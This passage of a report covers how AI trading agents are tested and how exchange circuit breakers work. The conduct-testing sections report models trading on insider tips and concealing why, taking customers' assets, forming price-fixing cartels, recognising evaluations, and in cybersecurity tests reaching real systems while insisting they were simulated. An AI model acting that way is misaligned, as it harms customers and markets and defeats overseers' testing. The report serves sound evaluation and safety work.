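How alike the agents are matters more than how many there are. If the errors of every pair of n agents have the correlation ρ, their average forecast is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Wang and Saxena cite a prediction-market study in which ten language-model forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones. On this formula, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.68. With 400 agents and the same correlation, the figure rises only to about 1.5. Mixing models from different vendors may help less than one would expect, because *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that separate language models making live trading calls shared an error in the same direction, towards expecting prices to rise.

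However, Ren and colleagues report that in experiments at the Federal Reserve, language-model agents herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced traders who bought and sold at random with language models in a simulated market, and the price followed the share's underlying value more closely as the models accounted for more of the trading. Its conclusion that correlated behaviour need not be destabilising seems right, because agents that all buy an underpriced share push its price towards its value. But they push the price away from that value if they all believe the same false headline, so a test of many agents should include at least one shared mistake.

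Such a test does not require hundreds of running models. Wang and Saxena asked each model for 324 decisions across a range of prices, positions and headlines, then had simulated agents buy and sell at the rates they measured. A broker could do the same with its most popular agent. The rates are rough because there were only nine answers for each market state, and a decision that a model makes once in a hundred times would probably not appear among them. A firm also cannot copy its competitors' agents because it does not know their prompts and limits.

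### Conduct under test

Some tests check whether an agent will break the law when doing so is profitable. In the best-known example, from 2023, the safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 play an investment manager at a fictional firm that was under pressure to perform. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on the tip would be illegal, and the model had to explain its trade to its manager. According to Ren and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason. The strongest instruction against illegal trading brought the rate close to zero but did not eliminate the behaviour.

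*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that the experiment does not show an intent to deceive, because the model may have just continued a story about a deceitful trader. It also notes that the wording of the prompt substantially changed how often the model took the trade. Intent mostly does not matter to a broker, since the illegal order is the same either way. The sensitivity to wording is a bigger practical problem, because a rate measured with one prompt may not hold for a customer's prompt.

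Later tests also gave uneven results. In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy asked models to play the head of a financial company who could take customers' assets to repay its debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so. The team had at first failed to reproduce the trading half of Apollo's experiment. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the insider-trading scenario with added pressures. In one version poor results may lead to layoffs and the agent's deletion, in another regulators are watching closely, and in a third the agent has refused the tip in writing before it faces the trade. A firm could use these variations to find out which pressures its own prompts should avoid.

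Published results for 2026 models come mainly from simulated businesses. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of one simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, its successor in these tests, noted that price-fixing could violate US antitrust law and later moved towards it anyway. In TradeGauntlet, by contrast, newer Claude models set off no alerts for spoofing. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but good behaviour in an order book does not show that a model will behave well when it negotiates with competitors.

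These results are harder to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. For a randomly chosen transcript of each kind, the models rated the one from a test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

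It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, and another in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not their output said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

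A model that recognizes a test market as a simulation may behave worse in it than it would with real customers, so a poor result in a conduct test may overstate the risk. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that was often aware of being in a simulation and could use that to justify fixing prices, since no real people would be hurt. The more common worry is that a model will behave better under observation, in which case a good result may understate the risk.

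A developer can reduce the problem by making the test look like the live account, with the same tools, real share names and plausible balances. The developer can also use EvalDetectBench, which is open software, to measure how easily models recognise the test. Once the agent is live, the developer can compare its first orders with those it placed in paper trading under similar conditions. Orders are better evidence for this comparison than the agent's explanations. Ren and colleagues describe ReguSim, a test that records what an agent says separately from what it tries to trade. Agents in that test that cited the rules and sounded compliant did not always place compliant orders.

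### Test environments that are not sealed

If a test is so realistic that an agent cannot tell the test account from the live one, the agent cannot notice when a test order goes to the live account.

In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents mainly as failures of the test set-up. Anthropic's assessment of all four, published that September, put more of the blame on the models. One model had considerable evidence that the systems were real, but it kept stating that they were simulated and carried on. An experimental monitor that read the model's reasoning would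 have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to the same wrong conclusion.

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It recommends checking every route to the internet before a test begins and watching the logs while it runs.

The most dangerous link between a trading test and the real market is the connection to the broker. Paper and live accounts can use the same commands and differ only in their access key and web address, so one wrong setting can turn a stress test into real orders. The machine that runs the test should therefore hold no live key, and its network should block the live address. Telling the agent in its prompt that "this is only a simulation" is not enough and may make things worse, because an agent that believes it has less reason to stop when something looks real. After each test, the firm should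 also check the live account for unintended orders.

### Live trials with capped money

Once an agent has passed its simulated tests, its owner can let it trade a small amount of real money. A live trial reveals ordinary faults that don't show up in paper trading, such as orders that nobody will fill. Owners usually run the trial in stages, starting with an amount they can afford to lose entirely.

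*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that ran from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Six models received $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so someone who buys at 60 cents can gain 40 cents or lose 60. Every 15 to 45 minutes, the software gave each model current prices, its holdings and its recent results. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade in a fixed selection of markets, including weather, politics and share indices.

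Code outside the model checked every trade. A concentration cap limited the amount paid for positions in any one market to 15% of the account's value, or $1,500 at the start. The cap shrinks with the account, so five total losses in a row at the full 15% would still leave 44% of the money. A solvency check rejected any trade the account could not pay for, including fees, and the agents could not borrow or move money between accounts. The solvency check is simple on Kalshi because a contract can never lose more than its price, but the same check would not limit the loss on a short sale.

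All six models lost money:

| Model | Trades | Return | Largest drawdown | Settled bets won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 16.3% | 30.9% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | 424 | −20.0% | 30.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 18.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 25.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% |

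The limits worked as designed, so no agent could lose more than its $10,000 or stake everything on one market, but they did not stop any account from losing its money gradually. Newer models might well do better, and the result is narrow because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were about the weather. From 9 February, the same six models also had accounts on a second exchange, Polymarket, where they chose their own markets. The worst return there was −2.7%, and one model made no trades.

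The cap's main gap is that it applies to each market separately, so it treats related bets as separate risks. On 11 February, the Grok 4.20 account fell 9% in a little over five hours, from $10,196 to $9,279, because several related bets settled against it at the same time. Seven positions within the 15% cap can take up the whole account, and if all seven depend on the same cold front, the whole account is effectively on one bet.

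That account also shows that a short trial can mislead. On 6 February, after 17 consecutive days of correct predictions, it was up 15.5%. An owner who had planned a trial of under four weeks would have ended it then and probably given the agent more money.

### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose that an agent has the same small chance p of a serious failure each day, whatever happened on the other days. The chance of getting through n days without one is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

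(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

No account in Prediction Arena fell by 10% or more in one session during its 57 days. If such a fall counts as a failure, the daily failure rate could still be as high as 5.1%, or about 13 falls in a year of 250 trading days.

| Days without a failure | Highest plausible daily rate | Failures per 250 days at that rate |
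| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% | 35 |
| 57 | 5.1% | 13 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.25 |

The owner would need about 3,000 trading days without a failure, or 12 years, to show that a failure happens on fewer than one day in a thousand. If one failure occurs during a trial of n days, the upper bound on the daily failure rate rises to about 4.7/n.

When several accounts run at once, their days can be counted separately only if the accounts fail independently. Six accounts over 57 days make 342 account-days, which would lower the bound to about 0.9%, but these accounts were trading many of the same markets. Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst day, a loss of 2.6%, in the same session in which Grok 4.20 lost 9%. The days are not independent either. From two calm months, the owner learns almost nothing about how the agent behaves in a crash, and has to go back to a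 simulated market to test that.

The bound can still help an owner decide how much money to add at each stage. If a failure can cost at most L, then after n clean days the average loss from failures is at most 3L/n a day, at the same confidence. An owner who is willing to accept $10 a day could have $100 in the account after 30 clean days and $1,000 after 300. This works only if the account cannot lose more than the deposit, which rules out short sales and borrowed money. A new model version or prompt restarts the count, because the earlier clean days were a test of a different agent. If the provider replaces the model every three months, each trial lasts at most about 63 trading days, and the bound never falls much below 5% a day.

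## How exchange circuit breakers work

A firm can test its own agent, but it cannot test how every other trader will behave in a crash. For that case exchanges have circuit breakers, which stop people and programs alike. (The next section looks at whether these pauses calm markets.)

Anyone who designs a circuit breaker has to make six choices: which quantity to monitor, what reference value to compare it with, how large a move must be, how quickly it must happen, how long to pause and how to restart. The two main US rules differ on most of them:

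| Choice | Market-wide halt | Limit Up-Limit Down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity monitored | The S&P 500 index | The best offers to buy and sell one stock |
| Reference value | Previous day's close | Average trade price over five minutes |
| Threshold | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% | A rise or fall of 5%, 10% or 20% for most stocks |
| Time window | Since the previous close | Five minutes |
| Pause | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day after a 20% fall | Five minutes, after a 15-second warning stage |
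| Restart | An auction in each stock | An auction in that stock |

During a pause the exchange collects orders but executes none. It then restarts trading at the single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose buyers want 200 shares at up to $9.90 and another 300 at up to $9.70, while sellers offer 100 at $9.50 or more and 300 at $9.70 or more. Only 200 shares would trade at $9.90 and only 100 at $9.50, but all 400 shares on offer would trade at $9.70, so the exchange executes every trade at that price. A large sell order can still lower the auction price, but it can't fill one waiting buy order after another before new buyers have time to respond.

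### The market-wide halt

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 23%. A presidential task force investigated the crash and recommended circuit breakers, which would give traders time to find out what was happening. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced them in 1988. The early thresholds were set as a fixed number of points on the Dow, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could trigger them. In October 1997, a fall of 550 points, only about 7%, closed the market early. Arthur Levitt, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), thought the closure was unnecessary, and the exchanges later switched to percentage thresholds.

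The current thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024). If the index closed at 1,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 930, 870 and 800, but no rise stops it. The halts at 930 and 870 last at least 15 minutes, and at 800 the market closes for the day. The 7% and 13% thresholds apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can stop trading only once a day. After a halt at 930, the index could recover to 990 and fall back to 871 without causing another halt.

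The halt also covers options and, as CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, futures on US share indices, so traders cannot move their selling to those markets.

On the NYSE, a market order still waiting when the halt begins stays in the book and takes part in the reopening auction. An agent may then sell at a price far from the one it saw when it decided to sell. The exchange accepts cancellations during the halt, so a kill switch can still remove the order if a person or rule triggers it in time. NYSE Arca, a sister exchange, also limits how far the auction price can move. If the auction can't be completed within those limits, the exchange widens them and tries again five minutes later.

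The rule halts trading after a 7% market decline, whether the decline takes five minutes or five hours, although a notice in the Federal Register (2011) calls the halts "a speed bump for extremely rapid market declines." The notice explains that the halts should not prevent prices from reaching a new level. They stopped trading on four days in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) later made the rule permanent.

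### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began to sell a large number of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, and orders waiting to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, but CME runs the exchange, so it is not an independent source.

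The market-wide halt did not trigger, because the Dow fell by about 9% at worst and the lowest threshold was then 10%. Some individual stocks fell much further, and a few trades went through at one cent a share. US exchanges had no common rule for pausing trading in a single stock during such a crash.

The exchanges first tried a five-minute pause for large stocks that had moved 10% within five minutes. That pause began only after a trade at the extreme price, so one mistaken trade could trigger it. According to an SEC order on GovInfo, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) replaced this pause. LULD prevents trades at extreme prices and pauses the stock only if the pressure on its price continues. The SEC approved LULD as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

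### Limit Up-Limit Down step by step

LULD starts from a reference price, normally the average price of the stock's trades over the last five minutes. Each trade counts once, whatever its size. The price bands lie a set percentage above and below the reference price:

band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The percentage depends on the stock's tier and on the previous day's closing price. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indices and the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds, and Tier 2 contains nearly everything else. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives these percentages:

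| Previous close | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

For a Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25, the bands are $23.75 and $26.25. The small company in the first example, with a share price of about $10, would probably be in Tier 2 and have bands at $9 and $11. The agent's 400-share sale, which left the highest buy offer at $9.90, would stay well within them. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the percentages double for all Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks at $3 or less.

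Exchanges must prevent trades outside the bands but can allow trades exactly at a band. If sellers of the $25 stock are offering 2,000 shares at $23.75 and nobody will buy at that price, the stock enters a limit state and the bands freeze. If the 2,000 shares have not all been bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, and trading in it stops on every US exchange. The same happens in reverse when the highest offer to buy reaches the upper band.

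After five minutes, the listing exchange tries to reopen the stock with an auction, and the auction price becomes the new reference price. According to the LULD Plan website, the pause can be extended by another five minutes. If a pause runs into the last ten minutes of the day, the stock does not reopen before the closing auction. A conventional algorithm can easily react within the 15-second limit state. TradingAgents needs over four minutes to make a decision, so it would miss the limit state but could complete one decision during the pause.

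Securities covered by the LULD Plan entered limit states 97,195 times in 2025 and were paused 10,763 times, or about 43 times per trading day. So roughly one limit state in nine led to a pause, and most ended before that point because someone traded or cancelled an order. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41% of the securities covered.

Sometimes the highest offer to buy is below the lower band while sellers are still offering shares inside the bands, which is called a straddle state. An agent cannot sell immediately, because the only available buyers are offering prices at which trades are forbidden, but trading does not pause automatically. The listing exchange may declare a pause if trading looks abnormal. There were over a million straddle states in 2025, a third of them in the first 15 minutes of trading, when the gap between buyers'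 and sellers' prices is often wide.

### How fast a price has to fall

Because the average follows the price, a slow enough fall never reaches the band. Suppose a price has been flat for at least five minutes and then falls by r percent of its starting value each minute, with trades spread evenly over time. After t minutes it is down by rt percent. For t up to 5, the five-minute average covers t minutes of falling prices, with an average drop of rt/2, and 5 − t minutes at the old price. The average itself is therefore down by

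(t/5) × (rt/2) = rt²/10

and the price lies below the average by

rt − rt²/10 = r(t − t²/10)

This gap grows until t = 5, when it reaches 2.5r. After that, the average falls as fast as the price, so the gap stays the same. To reach a 5% band, 2.5r must be about 5, so the price must fall by about 2% a minute.

In practice the band moves in steps. Under the LULD Plan (2023), a new reference price takes effect only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and it stays in force for at least 30 seconds. During a steady fall, the reference price can therefore be up to 1% above the current average. Adding this 1% to the gap gives 2.5r + 1 = 5, which lowers the necessary speed to about 1.6% a minute.

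Here is a $25 Tier 1 stock that falls by 50 cents, or 2% of its starting price, each minute:

| Minutes | Price | Five-minute average | Reference price in force | Lower band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 | $23.75 |
| 1 | $24.50 | $24.95 | $25.00 | $23.75 |
| 2 | $24.00 | $24.80 | $25.00 | $23.75 |
| 2.5 | $23.75 | $24.69 | $24.75 | $23.51 |
| 2.98 | $23.51 | $24.56 | $24.75 | $23.51 |

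After two and a half minutes the price reaches $23.75, but the band has just moved down to $23.51. The price reaches the new band about half a minute later, when the stock is down 6%. If the band had followed the average continuously, the price would have taken over a minute longer to reach it.

If the price falls by 25 cents a minute, it stays too close to the reference price to trigger a limit state, even though the reference price lags. The stock could fall to $20 in 20 minutes this way, for example if many agents sold at a steady pace. A small company's stock, which has a 10% band, would have to fall by a little over 3% a minute to trigger a limit state.

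### Fixed limits, volatility auctions and futures triggers

A daily price limit avoids this weakness by using a fixed reference price. On the main boards in Shanghai and Shenzhen, most shares cannot trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. Trading can continue at the limit, without a pause or an auction. But after news that justifies a 30% fall, buyers have no reason to pay the limit price, and sellers may have to wait for days. US index futures have a similar lower limit at 20%. CME Group's *U.S.-Based Equity Index Futures Price Limits* explains that trading can continue at or above the limit price for the rest of the day.

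US stock exchanges have chosen fixed limits for their new night session too. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that several of them are extending trading to the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. from 6 December 2026. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) bases the limits on two prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. For example, a stock that closed at $25 and last traded at $24 can trade overnight between $19.20 and $30.

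Each limit must also be at least $3 from its reference price, or $1 for stocks that closed below $1, so a $10 stock can move 30% in either direction. For a stock at $3 or less, the formula puts the lower limit at zero or below, which leaves no protection against a fall.

The overnight rule has no automatic pause. Exchanges block trades outside the limits, and the listing exchange may halt a stock for the rest of the night. The LULD Plan's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026) explains that too few people trade at night for a reopening auction to work well, and that the exchanges expect to introduce moving bands in 2027. Overnight trading made up only 0.8% of volume in the second quarter of 2026. But the exchanges' automatic protection is weakest at night, when an agent's US owner is probably asleep.

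European exchanges commonly use volatility auctions. Before executing a trade, the exchange checks whether the price would fall outside a permitted range. If so, it switches the stock to an auction, usually for a few minutes, without a 15-second limit state first. Many exchanges use two ranges. A narrow one around the last trade detects sudden jumps, and a wider one around the last auction price detects moves that build up in small steps. Each exchange sets its own ranges. ESMA, the EU regulator, has sent the European Commission draft rules that would make these methods more similar and specify what exchanges must publish about them, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers*.

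Futures exchanges also use much shorter windows. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes Velocity Logic, which detects price moves that go "too far, too fast" within very small time increments. If a contract's price moves by more than a set number of ticks in that time, the exchange briefly stops matching orders. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* explains that for equities, metals, energy, treasuries and currencies, the stop covers the whole group of related futures.

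A second CME tool, the dynamic circuit breaker, bases its price limits on the last hour of trading. According to CME Group's *What are Dynamic Circuit Breakers?*, the exchange multiplies the previous day's settlement price by a percentage to get the permitted move. It subtracts this from the highest price of the last 60 minutes to get the lower limit, and adds it to the lowest price to get the upper limit. With a settlement price of 5,000 and a percentage of 5%, the permitted move is 250 points. If the highest price in the last hour was 5,100, the lower limit is 4,850. If the price then falls, the lower limit stays at 4,850 until that high is an hour old.

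The choice of reference value matters most when a price falls steadily. This table assumes a fall of 1% a minute that starts from a flat price equal to the previous close:

| Rule | Reference value | Time to reach the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hour-long window with a 5% limit | Highest price in the last hour | 5 minutes |
| US market-wide halt, first threshold | Previous close of the index | 7 minutes |
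| Daily price limit of 10% | Previous close | 10 minutes |
| US overnight limit of 20%, stocks above $15 | Close and 7:45 p.m. price | 20 minutes |
| LULD with a 5% band | Five-minute average | More than 30 minutes |

LULD's reference price moves with the stock because a stock sometimes has to reach a new price, and a fixed reference would interrupt trading on the way. As a result, a slow slide can avoid triggering a pause. The market-wide halt doesn't solve this problem, since one falling stock barely moves the index. Another US rule does respond to a slow slide, but it restricts only short sales, once a stock is 10% below its previous close.

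### Triggers based on volume or message rate

An exchange could also pause trading based on the number of shares traded or the number of messages it receives (instructions to place, change or cancel orders). This might trigger a pause before a malfunctioning agent has moved the price.

The 2017 EU regulation that sets the conformance test also requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second. If the limit is 500 and a faulty program sends 2,000, the exchange can reject or delay the extra 1,500. This slows one member while everyone else keeps trading, so it is more a speed limit than a circuit breaker. It does little about language-model agents, because one that places an order every four minutes will never reach the limit, and several hundred of them at different brokers would not stand out either.

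EU law also has a trigger based on volume, but its aim is to keep enough trading in public view. Some venues match orders in a share without displaying them first, at a price taken from another exchange. If such trades exceed 7% of all EU trading in the share over a year, the venues must stop them for three months.

Most venues use price rather than volume to decide when to pause the whole market, mainly because high volume is often harmless. Trading is heavy after earnings reports, when an index changes its members, and at the end of the day. A pause at those times would interrupt people trading at sensible prices. Low volume can also be dangerous, because selling a few hundred shares of a thinly traded stock may be enough to cause a large fall.

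During the Flash Crash, trading volume was a poor guide to how much selling the market could absorb. In the 14 seconds before trading paused, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 E-mini contracts, mostly with one another, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200 contracts. A fund manager's program responded to this volume by selling faster.

Another problem with using message counts to pause the market is that a trader could deliberately trigger a pause by placing and cancelling thousands of orders, at little or no cost. Pushing the price to a band, by contrast, normally means buying or selling real shares at a bad price. Market makers also cancel orders constantly in normal business, which is why TradeGauntlet's block on frequent cancellers kept locking out a legitimate one. A market-wide pause with the same trigger would have stopped everyone else's trading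 too.

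## Whether trading pauses calm markets

Prices cannot move during a halt, so supporters have to show that the market is calmer afterwards than it would have been if trading had continued. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so the evidence consists of models, studies of price data and a few dramatic days on which exchanges stopped trading.

### What a pause gives traders time to do

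In a panic, sellers usually arrive faster than buyers. A program can sell within a millisecond, while a pension fund willing to buy at 10% below yesterday's price may need ten minutes to approve the purchase. If trading continues, the price falls to whatever the few buyers already present will pay, whereas a pause gives the fund time to join the reopening auction. Supporters of pauses point to the recovery of E-mini prices after the five-second pause in the Flash Crash. IEX's *price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1* (2020) describes a consensus that the market-wide halt should also have triggered that day.

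People can also use a pause to check the news. After a fake press release about Emulex in 2000, Nasdaq halted the stock for about three hours. The company denied the story, and the shares recovered most of their loss by the end of the day. A five-minute pause would probably have ended before the denial.

Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may need the time too. When their shares fall, their broker demands more cash (a margin call) and sells the shares if it does not arrive. Those sales push the price down and lead to more margin calls. A 15-minute halt can interrupt this cycle, but only if investors have money ready to send.

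The same halt prevents people from selling when they need to. A market maker who has just bought shares, and would normally offset the risk by selling futures, has to carry that risk until trading resumes. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver says coordination between exchanges worked very well during regular hours in March 2020. But it argues that markets should let traders exchange risk continuously, and it wants changes to the rules for overnight trading and the opening. Traders who cannot sell in one market may also sell something similar in another. US rules halt trading in shares, options and index futures together, but they cannot halt trading on foreign exchanges or in cryptocurrencies.

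### The magnet effect

Traders' fear of being trapped by a halt can trigger one. Economists call this the magnet effect because the price seems to be drawn towards the threshold.

Suppose an investor with $2,000 borrows another $8,000 and buys $10,000 of shares. The market falls by 6%, so the shares are worth $9,400 and the investor has $1,400 left after the debt. Trading will halt if the fall reaches 7%. If it halts and the shares reopen 15% lower, the investor loses $1,410 and is bankrupt. The investor could sell as prices fell in an open market but not during a halt, so it is safer to sell early. Selling half the shares now would cut the later loss to $705. If thousands of investors do the same, their selling pushes the market past the 7% threshold and triggers the halt.

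Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this kind of behaviour mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. They compared two versions of the same market, one with a circuit breaker and one without, so any difference in prices had to come from the breaker. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose sharply, trading increased and large falls became more likely than large rises. The breaker also generally lowered share prices, according to MIT Sloan's account of the research. In an early draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

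Finding this effect in real prices is harder, because a price near a threshold is likely to hit it anyway. If price changes are random and have no trend, the chance of reaching a threshold d points below the current price within an hour is approximately

2 × Φ(−d/s)

where s is the standard deviation of the hourly change, a measure of the typical move, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. These are the chances for a calmer and a more nervous market:

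| Distance to threshold | Chance if s = 1 point | Chance if s = 1.5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 5% | 18% |
| 1 point | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 62% | 74% |

When the index moves from two points above the threshold to one, the chance of a halt rises from 5% to 32% without any magnet effect. If traders' fear of the halt then raises s to 1.5, the chance rises to 50%, and only this second increase is the magnet effect. Bad news also raises s, so a study has to separate the two causes.

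Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, using how far the current price was from triggering the circuit breaker. The data supported the model. But the S&P 500 rarely came close to a 7% fall in those years, and most of the days when it did were in March 2020, when a lot of bad news could also have made traders nervous.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) used high-frequency data on stocks that reached their own upper price limits during a market collapse. On one measure, the limit's pull on prices grew six-fold when the market index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. The sample was small, though, and the result concerns prices rising to a ceiling, so it is weak evidence about panic selling.

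Hiding the threshold may not help. In a comparison of two European exchanges, volatility auctions calmed prices equally well whether or not the thresholds were disclosed, perhaps because traders can estimate them from trade data. Shorter auctions and narrower price ranges worked better. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering a halt when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level. This weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model, but the proposal still needs to be tested on real trading.

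### China's four-day breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7% the market closed for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January it fell 5% less than 15 minutes after the opening, and reached 7% after another minute or two of trading. The authorities suspended the rule from the next day.

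*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation. The second fall on 7 January was so fast that it looks as if sellers were rushing to get out. Once trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would have stopped them from selling for the rest of the day, whereas US investors have six points between the first halt and the next.

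But investors had other reasons to sell. China's currency was weakening, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. On 11 January, with no breaker in force, the CSI 300 fell about 5% again, and over the month it lost about a fifth of its value. The breaker probably made the two falls faster, but it cannot explain the whole decline, and two days are too few to estimate how much it added.

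### Single-stock pauses on 24 August 2015

US shares opened sharply lower on 24 August 2015 after a steep fall in China. The S&P 500 was down a little over 5% at its lowest, so the market-wide halt did not trigger. SEC staff later counted 1,278 LULD pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Most of the pauses were in the funds.

The prices of these funds are unusually easy to check, because each fund owns shares whose value traders can look up. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, about five times as far as the index. Dealers normally prevent such a gap by buying the cheap fund and selling the shares it holds. That morning many shares opened late or were paused, so dealers could not work out what a fund was worth or protect themselves after buying it, and many stopped bidding.

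As prices recovered, the rules paused some funds again because their reference prices still dated from the panic. The S&P 500 ended the day down 3.9%.

The gap between the fund and the index proves that some prices were badly wrong, but the pauses were only one cause. The late openings and heavy selling would have hurt the funds even without the pauses. The episode does show that pausing one security can damage the market for another that depends on it. The exchanges later limited how far the price can move in a reopening auction.

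### The four US halts of March 2020

All four halts came at the first threshold, a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy quotes NYSE's view that prices settled close to the 7% threshold after three of the four halts and mostly stayed there until the close. This is fair for 9 March but too favourable for 12 March, when the index closed another two and a half percentage points lower. The center also observes that the falls appeared to accelerate towards the threshold, which is consistent with the magnet effect, where traders rush to trade before a halt. But this doesn't explain 16 March well, because the halt came almost as soon as the market opened and share traders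 had no time to rush ahead of it.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used records of individual trades and a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a group affected by an event and subtracts the change in a comparison group. Immediately after the market reopened from a halt, prices were more volatile and the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices was wider. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest, which fits the argument that a pause gives buyers time to arrive. The comparison is difficult because the halts stopped every US stock at once, leaving no unaffected US stocks to compare with.

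Research by WFE, the trade association of the world's exchanges, also found that the halts helped. WFE has an interest in that finding because its members run the circuit breakers, but the difference-in-differences study supports part of it.

Foreign markets are a poor comparison. On 12 March the main German index fell 12% without a market-wide halt, while the US market fell 9.5% with one. But European shares were also reacting to a US ban on travel from Europe and a disappointing decision by the European Central Bank, so the difference may have nothing to do with the halt.

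### Korea's tenth halt of the year

South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 6 November 2026, after its main index, the KOSPI, fell more than 8%. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes the selling to a fall in US technology shares. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres. The halt began at 9:03, three minutes after the market opened, so most of the fall reflected overnight news, and there was little time for a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt.

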